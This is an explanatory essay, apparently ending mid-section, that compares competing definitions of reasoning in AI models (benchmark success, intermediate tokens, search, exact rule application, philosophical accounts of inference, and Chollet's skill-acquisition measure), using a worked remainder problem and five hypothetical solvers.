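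Their main example is personality, where the problem is especially bad. Many personality tests have balanced questions, so a model can score near the human average by giving the same response to all of them. Doing this would fail on a good set of matrix puzzles, but a model could still get a high score there through recall, so hard reasoning tests address only part of the objection.

In people, scores on tests of on-the-spot reasoning strongly predict scores on other cognitive tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues concede that this may not be true of AI systems. They therefore give reasoning no more weight than speed or hearing.

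Human tests can also make a model look less capable than it is. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warn that tests can either overestimate or underestimate a model's ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model that fails because of a prompt's format to a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she doesn't understand the wording. It adds that people often get instructions and practice trials when models get neither.

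Better tests can address much of the objection. Parity requires holding people and machines to the same standard of evidence, and a student who had seen the exam in advance would not get credit for reasoning either. Keeping tasks private prevents a model from recalling the exact questions, and varying the format exposes tricks that work in only one format. Hendrycks and colleagues kept their matrix puzzles private, and they recommend rephrasing public questions or replacing them with similar ones.

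These precautions do not establish measurement invariance. A new matrix puzzle may follow a rule that appeared thousands of times in the model's training data, and a human baseline shows how well people did but not whether they and the model used the same ability. Percentiles are particularly doubtful, because a model that beats 90% of people on one set of puzzles might not do so on another. Sühr and colleagues note that rankings of models trained on the same data tend to hold up on related tests, but that comparisons between models and people probably don't hold up in the same way.

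Still, they propose to fix this by designing tests for AI systems, and such tests could also judge a model by its answers. Their objection is much stronger against borrowing human tests than against judging reasoning by results.

### How this view judges the five solvers

All five solvers correctly said that 7^100 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5. One right answer is weak evidence of an ability, so a tester following Google DeepMind's protocol would ask more questions before crediting any of them with it.

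The solver with the shortcut and the one with invalid steps would fail the question about 7^50. The solver that recalled the first answer would also fail, unless it had memorised this one too. The solver with valid steps would pass but get no extra credit for showing them. The silent solver would also pass if it kept giving right answers.

Testers need to vary the questions more for a machine than for a person. There are about 9.8 million questions of this form with bases from 2 to 100, exponents from 2 to 1,000 and divisors from 2 to 100. No person could memorise all the answers, but a computer could store them in a small file, so testers would also have to change the kind of question, for example by asking which exponents leave remainder 4. Under this definition, a solver that kept answering correctly across a wide enough range would count as reasoning, even if nobody ever found out how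 it produced its answers.

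## Reasoning as steps computed before the answer

Many engineers use "reasoning" to mean the steps a model takes to reach an answer, rather than the answer. Zhou uses it to mean the intermediate tokens themselves. He shows two correct replies to a question about the phrase "artificial intelligence", and labels the immediate one "no reasoning" and the one with intermediate steps "reasoning".

Zhou also argues that a model can reason in this sense before anyone trains it to. In his example, someone has 3 apples, their father has 2 more, and the question is how many the two have together. A model that always writes its most probable next token replies "5 apples". If it starts with a less probable token, it may write that the father has 5 apples and that 3 + 5 = 8. The model also assigns much higher confidence to answers it reaches this way. Zhou presents later training as a way to make such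 replies the most probable ones.

### From o1 to adjustable effort

In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, the company reported that accuracy on AIME rose with the amount of reinforcement learning and with the time the model spent on each problem. Both charts use a logarithmic scale for computation, so steady gains required multiplying the computation, not just adding to it. OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o:

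| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 92.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 69.2% |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 90.8% |
| Codeforces, percentile among human competitors | 11th | 89th |

These scores are old, and the best models of 2026 have little room left to improve on AIME or GPQA Diamond. The gains were largest in mathematics, programming and physics, where a problem often takes several calculations, and much smaller in biology. However, biology makes up only a tenth of GPQA Diamond, so its figure is noisy, and MMLU scores had less room to rise. The two models were also trained differently, so the table does not isolate the effect of working longer before answering.

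OpenAI also reported higher AIME scores for o1 when it made many attempts at each problem. Its score rose to 83% when the most common answer from 64 attempts was used, and to 93% when a scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts. These gains didn't require longer attempts, so some of what people call "thinking longer" is making more attempts.

According to Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, reasoning models had become a standard part of new releases by mid-2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, each with about five or six effort settings.

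In their instructions for developers, the labs now describe reasoning as something they count and charge for. According to the GPT-5.5 version of OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a reply may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. In one sample reply, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens, which customers pay for but can't read.

Anthropic's *Thinking* contrasts thinking with answering in a single pass, which requires a model to get everything right on the first try. With thinking on, Claude restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons whatever fails. Customers can see at most a summary of this thinking, written by a different model. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* adds that Claude decides on each request whether to think, and may answer a simple factual question directly. Under Zhou's definition, the same model can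 therefore reason in some replies but not in others.

Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a model that "reasons internally before responding". "Internally" here means that the model generates thinking tokens the customer doesn't see, though Google charges for them. Google gives "Where was DeepMind founded?" as an example of a task that needs no thinking. Its examples of tasks that need the most include the first problem of AIME 2025, which asks for the sum of all bases b > 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. Few people could see the answer at once, but each step towards it is easy. In base b the numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 has to divide 56. That leaves b = 21 and b = 49, so the answer is 70.

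### Which problems reward longer thinking

Noam Brown, one of o1's developers, described reasoning by the type of problem it helps with rather than by the tokens a model produces. In a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, he said reasoning problems are those where it helps to consider more options and think for longer. Sudoku qualifies because a person with enough time could try the possibilities and would easily recognise the solution. Naming the capital of Bhutan doesn't qualify, because someone who doesn't know it could think for two years without getting any closer. Brown added that he was not offering the canonical definition.

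He also suggested calling this a "generator-verifier gap", meaning that a correct solution is hard to produce but easy to recognise. This idea is narrower because it excludes some problems that benefit from longer thinking. For example, most people need pen and paper to multiply two ten-digit numbers, but checking the product takes about as much work as finding it. OpenAI has since trained models on tasks that are hard to verify. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Brown and two colleagues discuss how they used this training to reach gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

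If performance depends on how long a model works, a score means little unless readers also know how much computation was used. In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown argued for replacing single benchmark scores with curves of performance against computation.

### Why a single pass has fixed depth

There is also a mathematical argument that intermediate tokens let a model solve problems it otherwise couldn't. A language model produces each token in a forward pass, which is one run of the network over the text so far. Most current models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position in the text gathers information from other positions and transforms it. All positions can do this at the same time, but the layers must run one after another. A forward pass through a model with 100 layers therefore has 100 sequential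 stages, however long the text is.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what this implies by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each computing a simple function of its inputs. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is roughly the number of operations that have to happen one after another.

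TC0 is the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The gates are NOT, AND, OR and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. All except NOT can take any number of inputs. Deciding a yes-or-no vote among a million people is in TC0, since a single MAJORITY gate can do it.

To show that a single pass stays within TC0, researchers replace each layer with a constant-depth circuit that does the same computation. Attention, the part of a layer that gathers information from other positions, averages numbers across the text, which requires MAJORITY gates. Researchers then connect the circuits in order. The total depth doesn't grow with the input because the number of layers is fixed. The proof assumes that the model stores its numbers with limited precision, as real computers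 do.

Some problems seem to need more consecutive steps as the input gets longer. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives the example of simulating a finite-state machine, a device that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input. Tracking five cups through a long series of swaps is one such task. Another example is deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. If these problems lie outside TC0, no transformer can solve them at every length in a single pass, however well it is trained.

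Most complexity theorists expect that some problems a computer can solve in polynomial time lie outside TC0, but nobody has proved this. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, the question was still open as of August 2026.

### How extra tokens add computation

A chain of thought gets around the limit because the model adds each new token to the text and then runs again. Writing t tokens takes t sequential passes, and each pass can use the tokens from earlier passes.

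Merrill and Sabharwal made this precise with Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write one symbol at a time on a tape. They proved that a transformer can simulate t(n) steps of a Turing machine by generating t(n) tokens, where n is the length of the input. The transformer has no tape, so each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer:

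1. adds up all the past movements to work out the position,
2. finds the last time the machine was there,
3. reads what the machine wrote at that time.

They also proved a limit in the other direction. An ordinary computer can reproduce whatever a transformer does with t(n) tokens in roughly t(n)² + n² steps. How much a chain of thought adds therefore depends on its length:

| Tokens before the answer | Number for an input of 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can do |
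|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| log n | About 10 | No known problem becomes solvable |
| n | 1,000 | Simulate any finite-state machine |
| n² | 1,000,000 | Decide whether a route exists in a one-way network |
| Any fixed power of n | Depends on the power | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

Zhou cites a related result, which he helped prove, that a constant-size transformer can solve any problem a circuit with T gates can solve if it generates a number of tokens proportional to T. He concludes that developers can make a model more capable by lengthening its output as well as by adding layers.

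These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also used an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified architecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta, however, list a later proof that transformers with the usual attention can simulate any Turing machine if they can write as many tokens as they need. The limits on a single pass concern inputs of unlimited length, so a model with 100 layers could well follow a dozen swaps of the cups without writing anything down.

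### Reasoning as search

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) builds on this theory but sets a stricter standard than Zhou. It distinguishes reasoning from two other ways of getting a right answer.

- Memorisation is reproducing text almost exactly. One of their examples is an MMLU question asking for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Nobody could derive the name "appeal to ignorance" from the question alone.
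- Comprehension is using learned associations that survive rewording. Asked where Sammy might go to be where the people are, a model can choose "populated areas" because the phrases are closely associated.
- Reasoning is searching for a connection between the input and the output through a chain of intermediate concepts.

They compare this with John Locke's seventeenth-century account of reasoning. Locke wrote that when the mind can't compare two ideas directly, it looks for other ideas to connect them.

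In the formal version, the search starts from an input x and moves through states s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on. The system chooses each transition fₜ based on the state it has just reached. It stops at the first state where the test H(x, sₜ) equals 1, which means it has reached the goal. The path and the number of steps both depend on the input, so a procedure with a fixed number of steps, such as three or five, does not qualify.

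A puzzle from Google's instructions shows how this works. Alice, Bob and Carol each live in a different house, one red, one green and one blue. Alice doesn't live in the red house, Bob doesn't live in the green one, and Carol doesn't live in the red or the green one. Suppose a solver places them in that order, trying the blue house first for each person, then green, then red. If no remaining house fits a person, the solver goes back to the last person who has another option. H equals 1 when all three people have a house that fits the clues.

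| State | Alice | Bob | Carol | H | What the solver does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | Blue | – | – | 0 | Places Bob |
| s₂ | Blue | Red | – | 0 | Carol can't have green, and Bob has no other option, so it moves Alice |
| s₃ | Green | – | – | 0 | Places Bob |
| s₄ | Green | Blue | – | 0 | Carol can't have red, so it moves Bob |
| s₅ | Green | Red | – | 0 | Places Carol |
| s₆ | Green | Red | Blue | 1 | Stops |

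If the last clue instead ruled out red and blue for Carol, she could take the green house right after s₂, and the search would stop at s₃. The solver follows the same rules in both cases, but the clues determine which moves it makes and when it stops.

Reasoning models vary the length of their working. OpenAI states that its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. Developers can also set a hard limit on tokens, and a model may reach it before writing any visible answer. Nwadike and colleagues object to fixed budgets because the work a search needs can grow without bound. Taken literally, that objection would rule out every real system and anyone with limited time, so it makes more sense as a requirement that the number of steps should vary.

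Their categories are harder to apply than their formula. They point out that a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain kind may have to reason to solve a fourth, whereas one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by association. Two models could therefore write identical steps when only one of them is reasoning, and someone who doesn't know the training data can't tell which.

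Some of their examples are also debatable. They classify a riddle from Humanity's Last Exam as memorisation. The riddle is about a man who looks like a porcupine in all the pictures and whose name is two words starting with the same letter. The answer is Saint Sebastian, whom artists usually paint full of arrows. Someone could recall the riddle, but they could also search for the answer by thinking of men in famous paintings and testing each one against the clues.

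Nwadike and colleagues propose testing whether a model stops at sensible times by measuring its accuracy under several token limits and averaging the results. This rewards models that need fewer steps, but it also rewards memorisation. A model that had memorised every answer would be right under even the tightest limit and get a perfect score.

### Useless tokens and silent computation

Zhou's definition is easy to apply, at least for a developer, who only has to check whether the model wrote anything before its answer. That text also costs money to generate and affects performance, and the definition doesn't depend on any claim about minds. Zhou reminds his audience that language models are trained to predict the next token and are not humans.

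Under these definitions, tokens can count as reasoning without contributing to the answer. OpenAI illustrates its summaries of reasoning with the question "What is the capital of France?" The summary includes a remark that the answer is well known, the idea of adding a hint of the city's charm, and a decision to keep the reply short. OpenAI counts these as reasoning tokens, but answering "Paris" required no inference. A model that wrote a thousand dots before every answer would also meet Zhou's definition. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof doesn't support counting such tokens as reasoning, since each token in their construction records a step that later tokens depend on. Researchers have tested how much the written steps affect the answer by altering them or replacing them with filler.

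Under Zhou's definition, steps that lead to a wrong answer still count as reasoning. One of Zhou's slides shows a December 2024 version of Gemini trying to make 2025 from the numbers 1 to 10, using each once, with only addition and multiplication. It usefully factors 2025 as 45 × 45 and answers (10 × 4 + 5) × (9 × 3 + 8 + 7 + 2 + 1). The arithmetic is right, but the answer leaves out 6, despite a claim in the output that every number was used. A correct answer would have been (10 × 4 + 5) × (3 × 6 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 2 + 1).

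The definition may also be too narrow, because a model can do useful computation within a single pass. For example, the remainder when a power of 7 is divided by 5 depends only on the last two digits of the exponent. A network could learn to map those digits to the correct one of four remainders. This method works for exponents of any length and needs no intermediate tokens, so Zhou would not call it reasoning.

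Nwadike and colleagues accept that reasoning can be internal, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who lost his speech but not his ability to reason. They prefer written steps because outsiders can inspect them, and because models that run efficiently on current hardware have to limit the computation in each pass. The first reason concerns how to find evidence of reasoning rather than how to define it. It is also weaker for the leading commercial models, since OpenAI and Anthropic show customers only summaries of the steps.

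### How this view judges the five solvers

Under Zhou's definition, the solver with valid steps and the one with invalid steps both reasoned about 7^100. The other three solvers did not, assuming that the one that recalled the answer and the one that used a shortcut wrote nothing before answering. If any of the three had written even a sentence like "I remember this one" before answering, it would have counted as reasoning.

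Nwadike and colleagues' definition gives different results. Recalling the answer is memorisation, and the shortcut about big round exponents is comprehension. The solver with valid steps needed a power of 2 that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5. If it tried the exponents in order, it did a small search, getting remainders of 2, 4, 3 and 1 and stopping at the fourth exponent. With 7 as the divisor, it would have stopped at the third. If it instead knew at once to use 2^4 because it had seen thousands of similar problems, its steps would probably count as comprehension.

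The solver with invalid steps applied a false rule about even exponents and never checked whether it had reached its goal, so it probably did not reason either. The silent solver might have searched internally, but its answer alone doesn't show whether it did.

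## Reasoning as a valid process of inference

Lawrence and Maasch, of Microsoft Research and Cornell Tech, define reasoning by how a system gets from one belief to the next. They think correct answers can't define it, because an answer is only the product of a process. They also reject written steps as a definition, because a person can write down a stream of wandering thoughts without inferring anything.

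The process matters for practical reasons. Nwadike and colleagues point out that people use a model's steps for debugging, teaching and running software tools, where one wrong step can do damage even if the final answer is right. For example, a model might calculate the correct dose for a patient only because two arithmetic errors cancel out. A nurse who copies the method for the next patient may give the wrong dose.

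### Beliefs, evidence and rules

Lawrence and Maasch informally define reasoning as selecting rules and applying them to prior beliefs and current evidence to update beliefs in a principled way. Beliefs here are the conclusions a system has drawn in earlier steps and any assumptions it started with. Evidence is information from outside the system, such as a question or a measurement. A rule can be a theorem, a formula, an algorithm or a law, as long as it maps the current situation to the next one unambiguously.

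The formal version describes the system's state at step t as

Sₜ = ⟨Bₜ, Eₜ, Rₜ⟩

where Bₜ is its current belief, Eₜ is the evidence so far and Rₜ is its set of rules. At each step new evidence may arrive, and the system then applies two of the rules it already has:

Bₜ = r_L(Bₜ₋₁, Eₜ)

Rₜ = r_M(Rₜ₋₁, Bₜ, Eₜ)

The local rule r_L updates the belief. The meta rule r_M updates the rules themselves, or leaves them as they are.

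A reasoner is a system that has a goal and carries out this process. It also needs a way to choose the next rule, and it may have a stopping rule. Lawrence and Maasch deliberately exclude the method of choosing from their definition of reasoning. A system can choose by calculation, by learned intuition or even at random, but it must apply the chosen rule exactly.

They defend three theses:

1. Researchers should define reasoning before they measure it, and explain why their test measures what they have defined.
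2. Reasoning is a process of exact rule application, and a system can learn its rules.
3. A reasoning process is valid because the system applies its rules exactly, whichever rules it selects.

### The remainder problem, line by line

The question about the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 5 needs only three rules.

- Replacement: replacing the base of a power with its own remainder does not change the remainder of the power.
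- Grouping: a power is unchanged if its factors are multiplied in equal groups first, so 2^100 equals (2^4)^25.
- Ones: 1 raised to any power is 1.

The evidence is the question, which stays the same. The rules also stay the same, so the meta rule does nothing. The stopping rule is met when the belief gives a single whole number from 0 to 4.

| t | Local rule | Belief Bₜ: the answer is the remainder of ... |
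|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 7^100 |
| 1 | Replacement, since 7 leaves 2 | 2^100 |
| 2 | Grouping, since 2^4 = 16 | 16^25 |
| 3 | Replacement, since 16 leaves 1 | 1^25 |
| 4 | Ones | 1 |

A different choice at t = 2 would also have been valid. Grouping the factors in fives gives 32^20, and replacement then gives 2^20. This route is longer, but each step still applies a rule exactly.

Meta rules matter when a system learns. Suppose a solver starts with the false rule that 2 raised to any even power leaves remainder 1. It then receives a worked calculation showing that 2^2 leaves remainder 4. A meta rule such as "delete any rule that conflicts with a checked calculation" would remove the false rule from Rₜ.

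### Valid steps and sound steps

Lawrence and Maasch call a transition from one state to the next valid if the system makes it by applying one of its own rules to the contents of its state. In logic, by contrast, an argument is valid if its premises guarantee its conclusion. Lawrence and Maasch call a valid transition sound if the beliefs, rules and evidence behind it are also true by some outside standard.

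A solver that holds the false rule about even powers can therefore go from 2^100 to 1 in a valid but unsound step. Lawrence and Maasch accept this because some fields may have no agreed truth. For example, two people with conflicting moral principles can both reason validly if each applies their own principles exactly.

A step is invalid if no rule of the system produces it. Suppose a solver has the correct replacement rule but mistakenly writes that 7 leaves remainder 3. It continues with 3^100, groups the factors to get 81^25, replaces 81 with 1 and answers 1. The process as a whole is invalid, even though the answer is right and three of the four steps are valid.

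### Reasoning zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves just like a conscious person but has no inner experience. By analogy, Lawrence and Maasch call a system a reasoning zombie if it appears to reason but lacks the internal mechanisms needed for validity. They hold that some AI systems are already imperfect zombies, but they do not try to settle whether today's reasoning models are reasoners.

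A perfect zombie would behave exactly like a reasoner in every situation, so no test of its behaviour could expose it. Lawrence and Maasch regard perfect zombies as purely theoretical. An imperfect zombie must behave differently from a reasoner in some situations, and they argue that testers can often find the difference in practice. Promising places to look include rare events, deliberate attacks and problems unlike those in the training data.

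Finding the right test can still be hard. In the slides for a revised version of their paper, *What is AI reasoning?* (2026), Lawrence and Maasch quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." For example, a solver that treated 7 as leaving remainder 3 when divided by 5 would get the right answer for every even exponent, so a tester who tried 7^100, 7^50 and 7^20 would miss the mistake. An odd exponent would reveal it, because 7^3 leaves remainder 3 and the solver would give 2.

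A wrong answer does not prove that a system is a zombie either, because a reasoner with a false rule also makes mistakes. The pattern of mistakes is more informative. A false rule should produce the same error whenever it applies, so errors that come and go with the wording of a question suggest that the system is not applying a stable rule.

### Broome on following a rule

The idea that reasoning is a rule-governed operation comes from philosophy, where John Broome developed it in his 2013 book *Rationality Through Reasoning*. In *Responses* (2016), a later reply to critics, Broome begins by noting that one belief can cause another without reasoning. For example, someone who sees the sun setting behind a tree on a hilltop may be reminded that a building once stood there, without inferring the second belief from the first.

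According to Broome, a person who reasons operates on the contents of their beliefs by following a rule. Following a rule takes more than behaving in line with it, because the rule has to set a standard that the person could fail to meet. Broome discusses Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who adds 2 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and sincerely thinks this is what the teacher meant. If the pupil's rule is whatever seems right to the pupil, the pupil can never get it wrong, so the rule sets no real standard.

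Broome looks for the standard in what he calls a steady disposition. Someone who adds up a long column of numbers several times may get different totals, but one total will usually come up most often. On his view, that total is the right one by the person's own rule, though they may miss it on any single attempt. Pettit objects in *Broome on reasoning and rule-following* that this helps explain the role of rules in reasoning but does not solve the classic problem Wittgenstein raised.

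Broome agrees with Lawrence and Maasch that someone who follows a mistaken rule is still reasoning, but he is more lenient about slips in applying a rule. He holds that a person who makes an error in a long sum is still following the rule of addition, whereas Lawrence and Maasch require a system to execute each rule exactly, "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes".

### Boghossian on taking premises to support a conclusion

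Some philosophers think that rule-following leaves out the reasoner's own view of the evidence. In *What is inference?* (2012), Paul Boghossian gives the example of waking up, remembering that it rained last night and concluding that the streets are wet. He is interested in inferences like this one, which a person makes consciously and voluntarily, even if quickly.

According to Boghossian's Taking Condition, a thinker infers a conclusion only if they take the premises to support it and draw it for that reason. The condition is easiest to see in slow, deliberate thought, which Boghossian (2019) breaks into stages in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*. A person considers something they believe, asks what follows from it, takes a certain conclusion to follow, checks whether that conclusion is plausible and then accepts it. He argues that without this psychological process, philosophers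 can't explain why people are responsible for managing their beliefs rationally.

The Taking Condition also seems to explain why certain statements sound absurd. *Against the Taking Condition* (McHugh and Way, 2016) gives the example of someone who infers from a horoscope that they will pass a test, while judging that the horoscope does not support this conclusion. If inferring involves taking the premises to support the conclusion, this person contradicts themselves. McHugh and Way reply that the combination is plainly irrational anyway, so the condition isn't needed to explain why it sounds absurd.

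Their main objections concern what the "taking" could be. Suppose someone reasons that their keys are in their bag or their jacket, that the keys are not in the jacket, and so that they are in the bag. If taking is a further belief, that the first two claims support the third, it might seem to be another premise. The person must then also take the enlarged set of premises to support the conclusion, which adds another premise, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll published this regress in 1895 as a conversation between Achilles and a tortoise. McHugh and Way add that young children and animals seem able to reason without a concept of support.

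Boghossian responds that taking may be a basic kind of mental state that philosophers can't analyse further. In a later paper, he concedes that quick inferences like the one about the rain do not seem to involve a separate state of taking. Wright (2012) concludes that philosophers should drop the condition. Broome avoids the regress differently. On his account, the reasoner is moved by a disposition to follow a rule, and a disposition is not another premise. Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, thinks this account leaves out too much, since reasoning has to reflect the reasoner's own take on the evidence.

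McHugh and Way still hold that an inference is an attempt to move from truths to further truths. On this view, someone who infers badly has made a mistake even if the conclusion is true by luck, which supports judging the process.

The philosophers' conditions would exclude many machines that Lawrence and Maasch's definition includes. A pocket calculator applies the rules of addition exactly, but it has no sense that its answer might be wrong, which Broome requires for following a rule, and it does not take its inputs to support its answer. Lawrence and Maasch leave out such conditions because they want a definition that researchers can test. They object that terms like "mental process" are too specific to people to be clearly useful for designing automated systems.

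### Exactness and human error

Taken literally, the demand for exactness would exclude much human reasoning. People lose track of a sum, forget a condition or apply a rule of thumb loosely, and most of us would still call this reasoning, though careless. Lawrence and Maasch reply that they make no claims about reasoning in people or animals. This avoids the objection, but their definition then can't support a comparison between models and people without further argument.

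Exact rules can handle uncertainty, because a rule can be about probabilities. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but gives a false positive for 9% of healthy people. Bayes' rule then gives someone who tests positive about a 9% chance of having the disease. The rule is exact and is applied exactly, even though it remains uncertain whether the person has the disease. If the 1% figure turns out to be wrong, the inference was valid but unsound.

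Exactness also matters more as reasoning gets longer. If a system performs each step correctly 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete 1,000 steps without an error only about 37% of the time.

One way to get exactness is to separate choosing a rule from applying it. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A language model can use any method to propose each step, and Lean accepts the step only if it follows from the rules. Together, the model and Lean fit the definition well. People learn less about the model when they check only a finished proof. The programs that confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed that its steps follow, but not that Claude applied the same rules when it found them.

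### What the definition lets in

A more serious problem is that almost any computation follows some rule. Lawrence and Maasch acknowledge this with two examples. A program that answers "4" to every question meets their definition because it applies its single rule exactly. A simple language model that predicts each word from the previous one, using counts from a collection of text, also reasons validly about word frequencies by their definition, even when the sentences it produces are false.

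The second example raises a difficulty for the idea of a reasoning zombie. A large language model also computes its probabilities by applying fixed mathematical operations. At that level of description, every reply, even one with bad arithmetic, results from rules, so it is hard to see how any working program could be a zombie.

Lawrence and Maasch reply that fitting the formal definition means little in itself, and that a useful reasoner must also suit its purpose. The program that always answers "4" fails at arithmetic because its rule is unsound for arithmetic. In their checklist for researchers, they ask for a reasoning process that is useful, nontrivial and goes beyond the ordinary operation of a machine-learning model. They also make researchers responsible for stating the beliefs, evidence and rules in each case.

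Because of this last requirement, "Does this model reason?" has no definite answer under their definition until someone specifies the rules. We can answer whether a model applies the rules of arithmetic exactly, for example, and the answer may be no even if the model follows its word-prediction rules perfectly. The definition is therefore more useful for testing specific claims about reasoning than for sorting systems into reasoners and zombies.

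### Looking inside a model

Someone who has named the rules still needs evidence that the model applies them. Customers of the leading AI companies can't inspect a model's internal computation, and the model's chain of thought may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. So for most commercial models, outsiders can sometimes show that a process was invalid but can't confirm that it was valid.

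Access to the model's internals would help, though researchers don't yet know exactly what to look for. Lawrence and Maasch's 2026 conference poster lists three open questions: whether a neural network's parameters can store rules, how to find those rules, and what would make the network apply them exactly.

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) shows how a solution's answer can interfere with a model's judgment of the steps. Researchers asked reasoning models to judge worked solutions, and trained a simple classifier to read from a model's internal activity whether the steps were valid. On some solutions with a correct answer but invalid steps, the internal signal shifted during the evaluation until it matched the answer instead of the steps. The experiment tested how models judge reasoning, not how they solve problems, but it suggests that asking a model to check its own process is not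 a safe substitute for an exact check.

Lawrence and Maasch think developers should bear the burden of proof. In their checklist, they ask developers whether each new belief provably comes from applying rules exactly and, if there is no proof, what the developers think is happening instead. They want researchers and marketing departments to stop using the word "reasoning" for systems that don't meet this standard.

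### Performance without guarantees

Lawrence and Maasch also answer two broader objections. One draws on "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that general methods using ever more computation tend to beat methods built on human expertise. Rule-based AI fell out of favour in the 1980s partly because its hand-written rules were hard to extend. Lawrence and Maasch reply that their definition does not require hand-written rules. They also point to Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which combine learned networks with exact symbolic methods to solve olympiad problems.

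The other objection is that if a system keeps getting high scores, its internal process hardly matters. Lawrence and Maasch accept that a zombie is good enough for some uses. They argue that other uses, particularly in medicine and policing, need guarantees, because a benchmark covers only a limited set of cases and a deployed system may face very different ones.

They go further and claim that any field that needs correct results also needs valid processes, since soundness requires validity. This is too strong. If a system guesses the two prime factors of a large number, anyone can multiply them to confirm the answer, so only the check has to be valid. Their argument is much more convincing for a medical diagnosis or a long-term forecast, where nobody can check the answer before acting on it.

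### Verdicts on the five solvers

The solver that correctly worked through the remainder problem reasoned validly and soundly, provided its written steps actually produced the answer.

The solver that relied on the false claim about even powers reasoned validly but unsoundly if that claim was one of its rules and it applied the rule exactly. If it had no such rule and only produced text that looked like an argument, it was a reasoning zombie. The same distinction applies to the solver with the shortcut, which may have been exactly applying the false rule that questions with a big round exponent have the answer 1.

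Lawrence and Maasch contrast reasoning with memorisation, so they presumably would not credit the solver that recalled the answer with reasoning. But their formal definition does not exclude that solver, because looking up a question in a stored list and returning the matching answer is an exact rule. No number of correct answers could prove whether the silent solver is a reasoner or a zombie.

A tester can get a stricter result by first naming the rules a solver must apply. If the solver must work out the remainder using true rules of arithmetic, the solvers that recalled the answer, used the shortcut or relied on the false claim about even powers all fail. The solver with correct steps passes, and the silent solver can't be judged until someone can examine how it works.

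## Reasoning as success on unfamiliar problems

Under the fourth definition, a system reasons only when it solves a problem that its existing knowledge and practice don't cover. This excludes looking up an answer in a stored list, which can count as reasoning under Lawrence and Maasch's formal definition.

The best-known case for judging systems this way comes from AI researcher François Chollet's paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which argues that developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like through built-in knowledge or training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning and could probably learn many other things. We can't conclude the same about a chess program, because its skill may come from the programmers who wrote it or from more practice games than a person could play in a lifetime.

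### Chollet's measure of intelligence

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill across a chosen range of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Skill is how well the system does on the task's test situations after training. Chollet measures the other three terms against the shortest computer program that performs the task well enough:

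- Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of that program that someone would still have to write, given the system as it started and the shortest program that handles every training situation perfectly. If doing well in training is enough to do well on the test, it is 0.
- Priors are the fraction that the system's starting knowledge already supplies.
- Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training. It can exceed 1, because a slow learner may need the same information several times.

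The full formula also weights each task by its value and averages over the different courses of training a system might go through.

Suppose two systems learn a new card game, each wins 90% of its test games, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.4 for both. The first starts with priors of 0.2 and needs experience of 0.8, so it scores 0.9 × 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.36. The second starts with priors of 0.5 and needs experience of 2.5, so it scores 0.9 × 0.4 / (0.5 + 2.5) = 0.12. Both would score 90% on an ordinary benchmark, but by Chollet's measure the first is three times as intelligent at this task. A system with the whole solution built in would score about zero, because it would have nothing left to generalise.

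Nobody can calculate these numbers exactly for a real model, because there is no general way to find the shortest program for a task. Chollet offers the formula as a guide to designing tests.

The forum post *Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning* reproduces remarks in which Chollet said that people use the word "reasoning" for two different things. One is retrieving a memorised template, such as the school method for solving ax + b = c, and filling in the numbers. The other is building a new method from known parts, as someone would have to do to solve the same equation knowing only how to add, subtract, multiply and divide. Chollet considered the second far more valuable and said that language models could not do it on their own.

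He compared the two to a studious pupil and a clever one who improvises. One forum user saw no evidence that the pupils differ in kind, and asked why the first couldn't be GPT-4 and the second GPT-6. GPT-6 now exists and does very well on the tests developed from Chollet's paper.

### What an ARC-AGI test looks like

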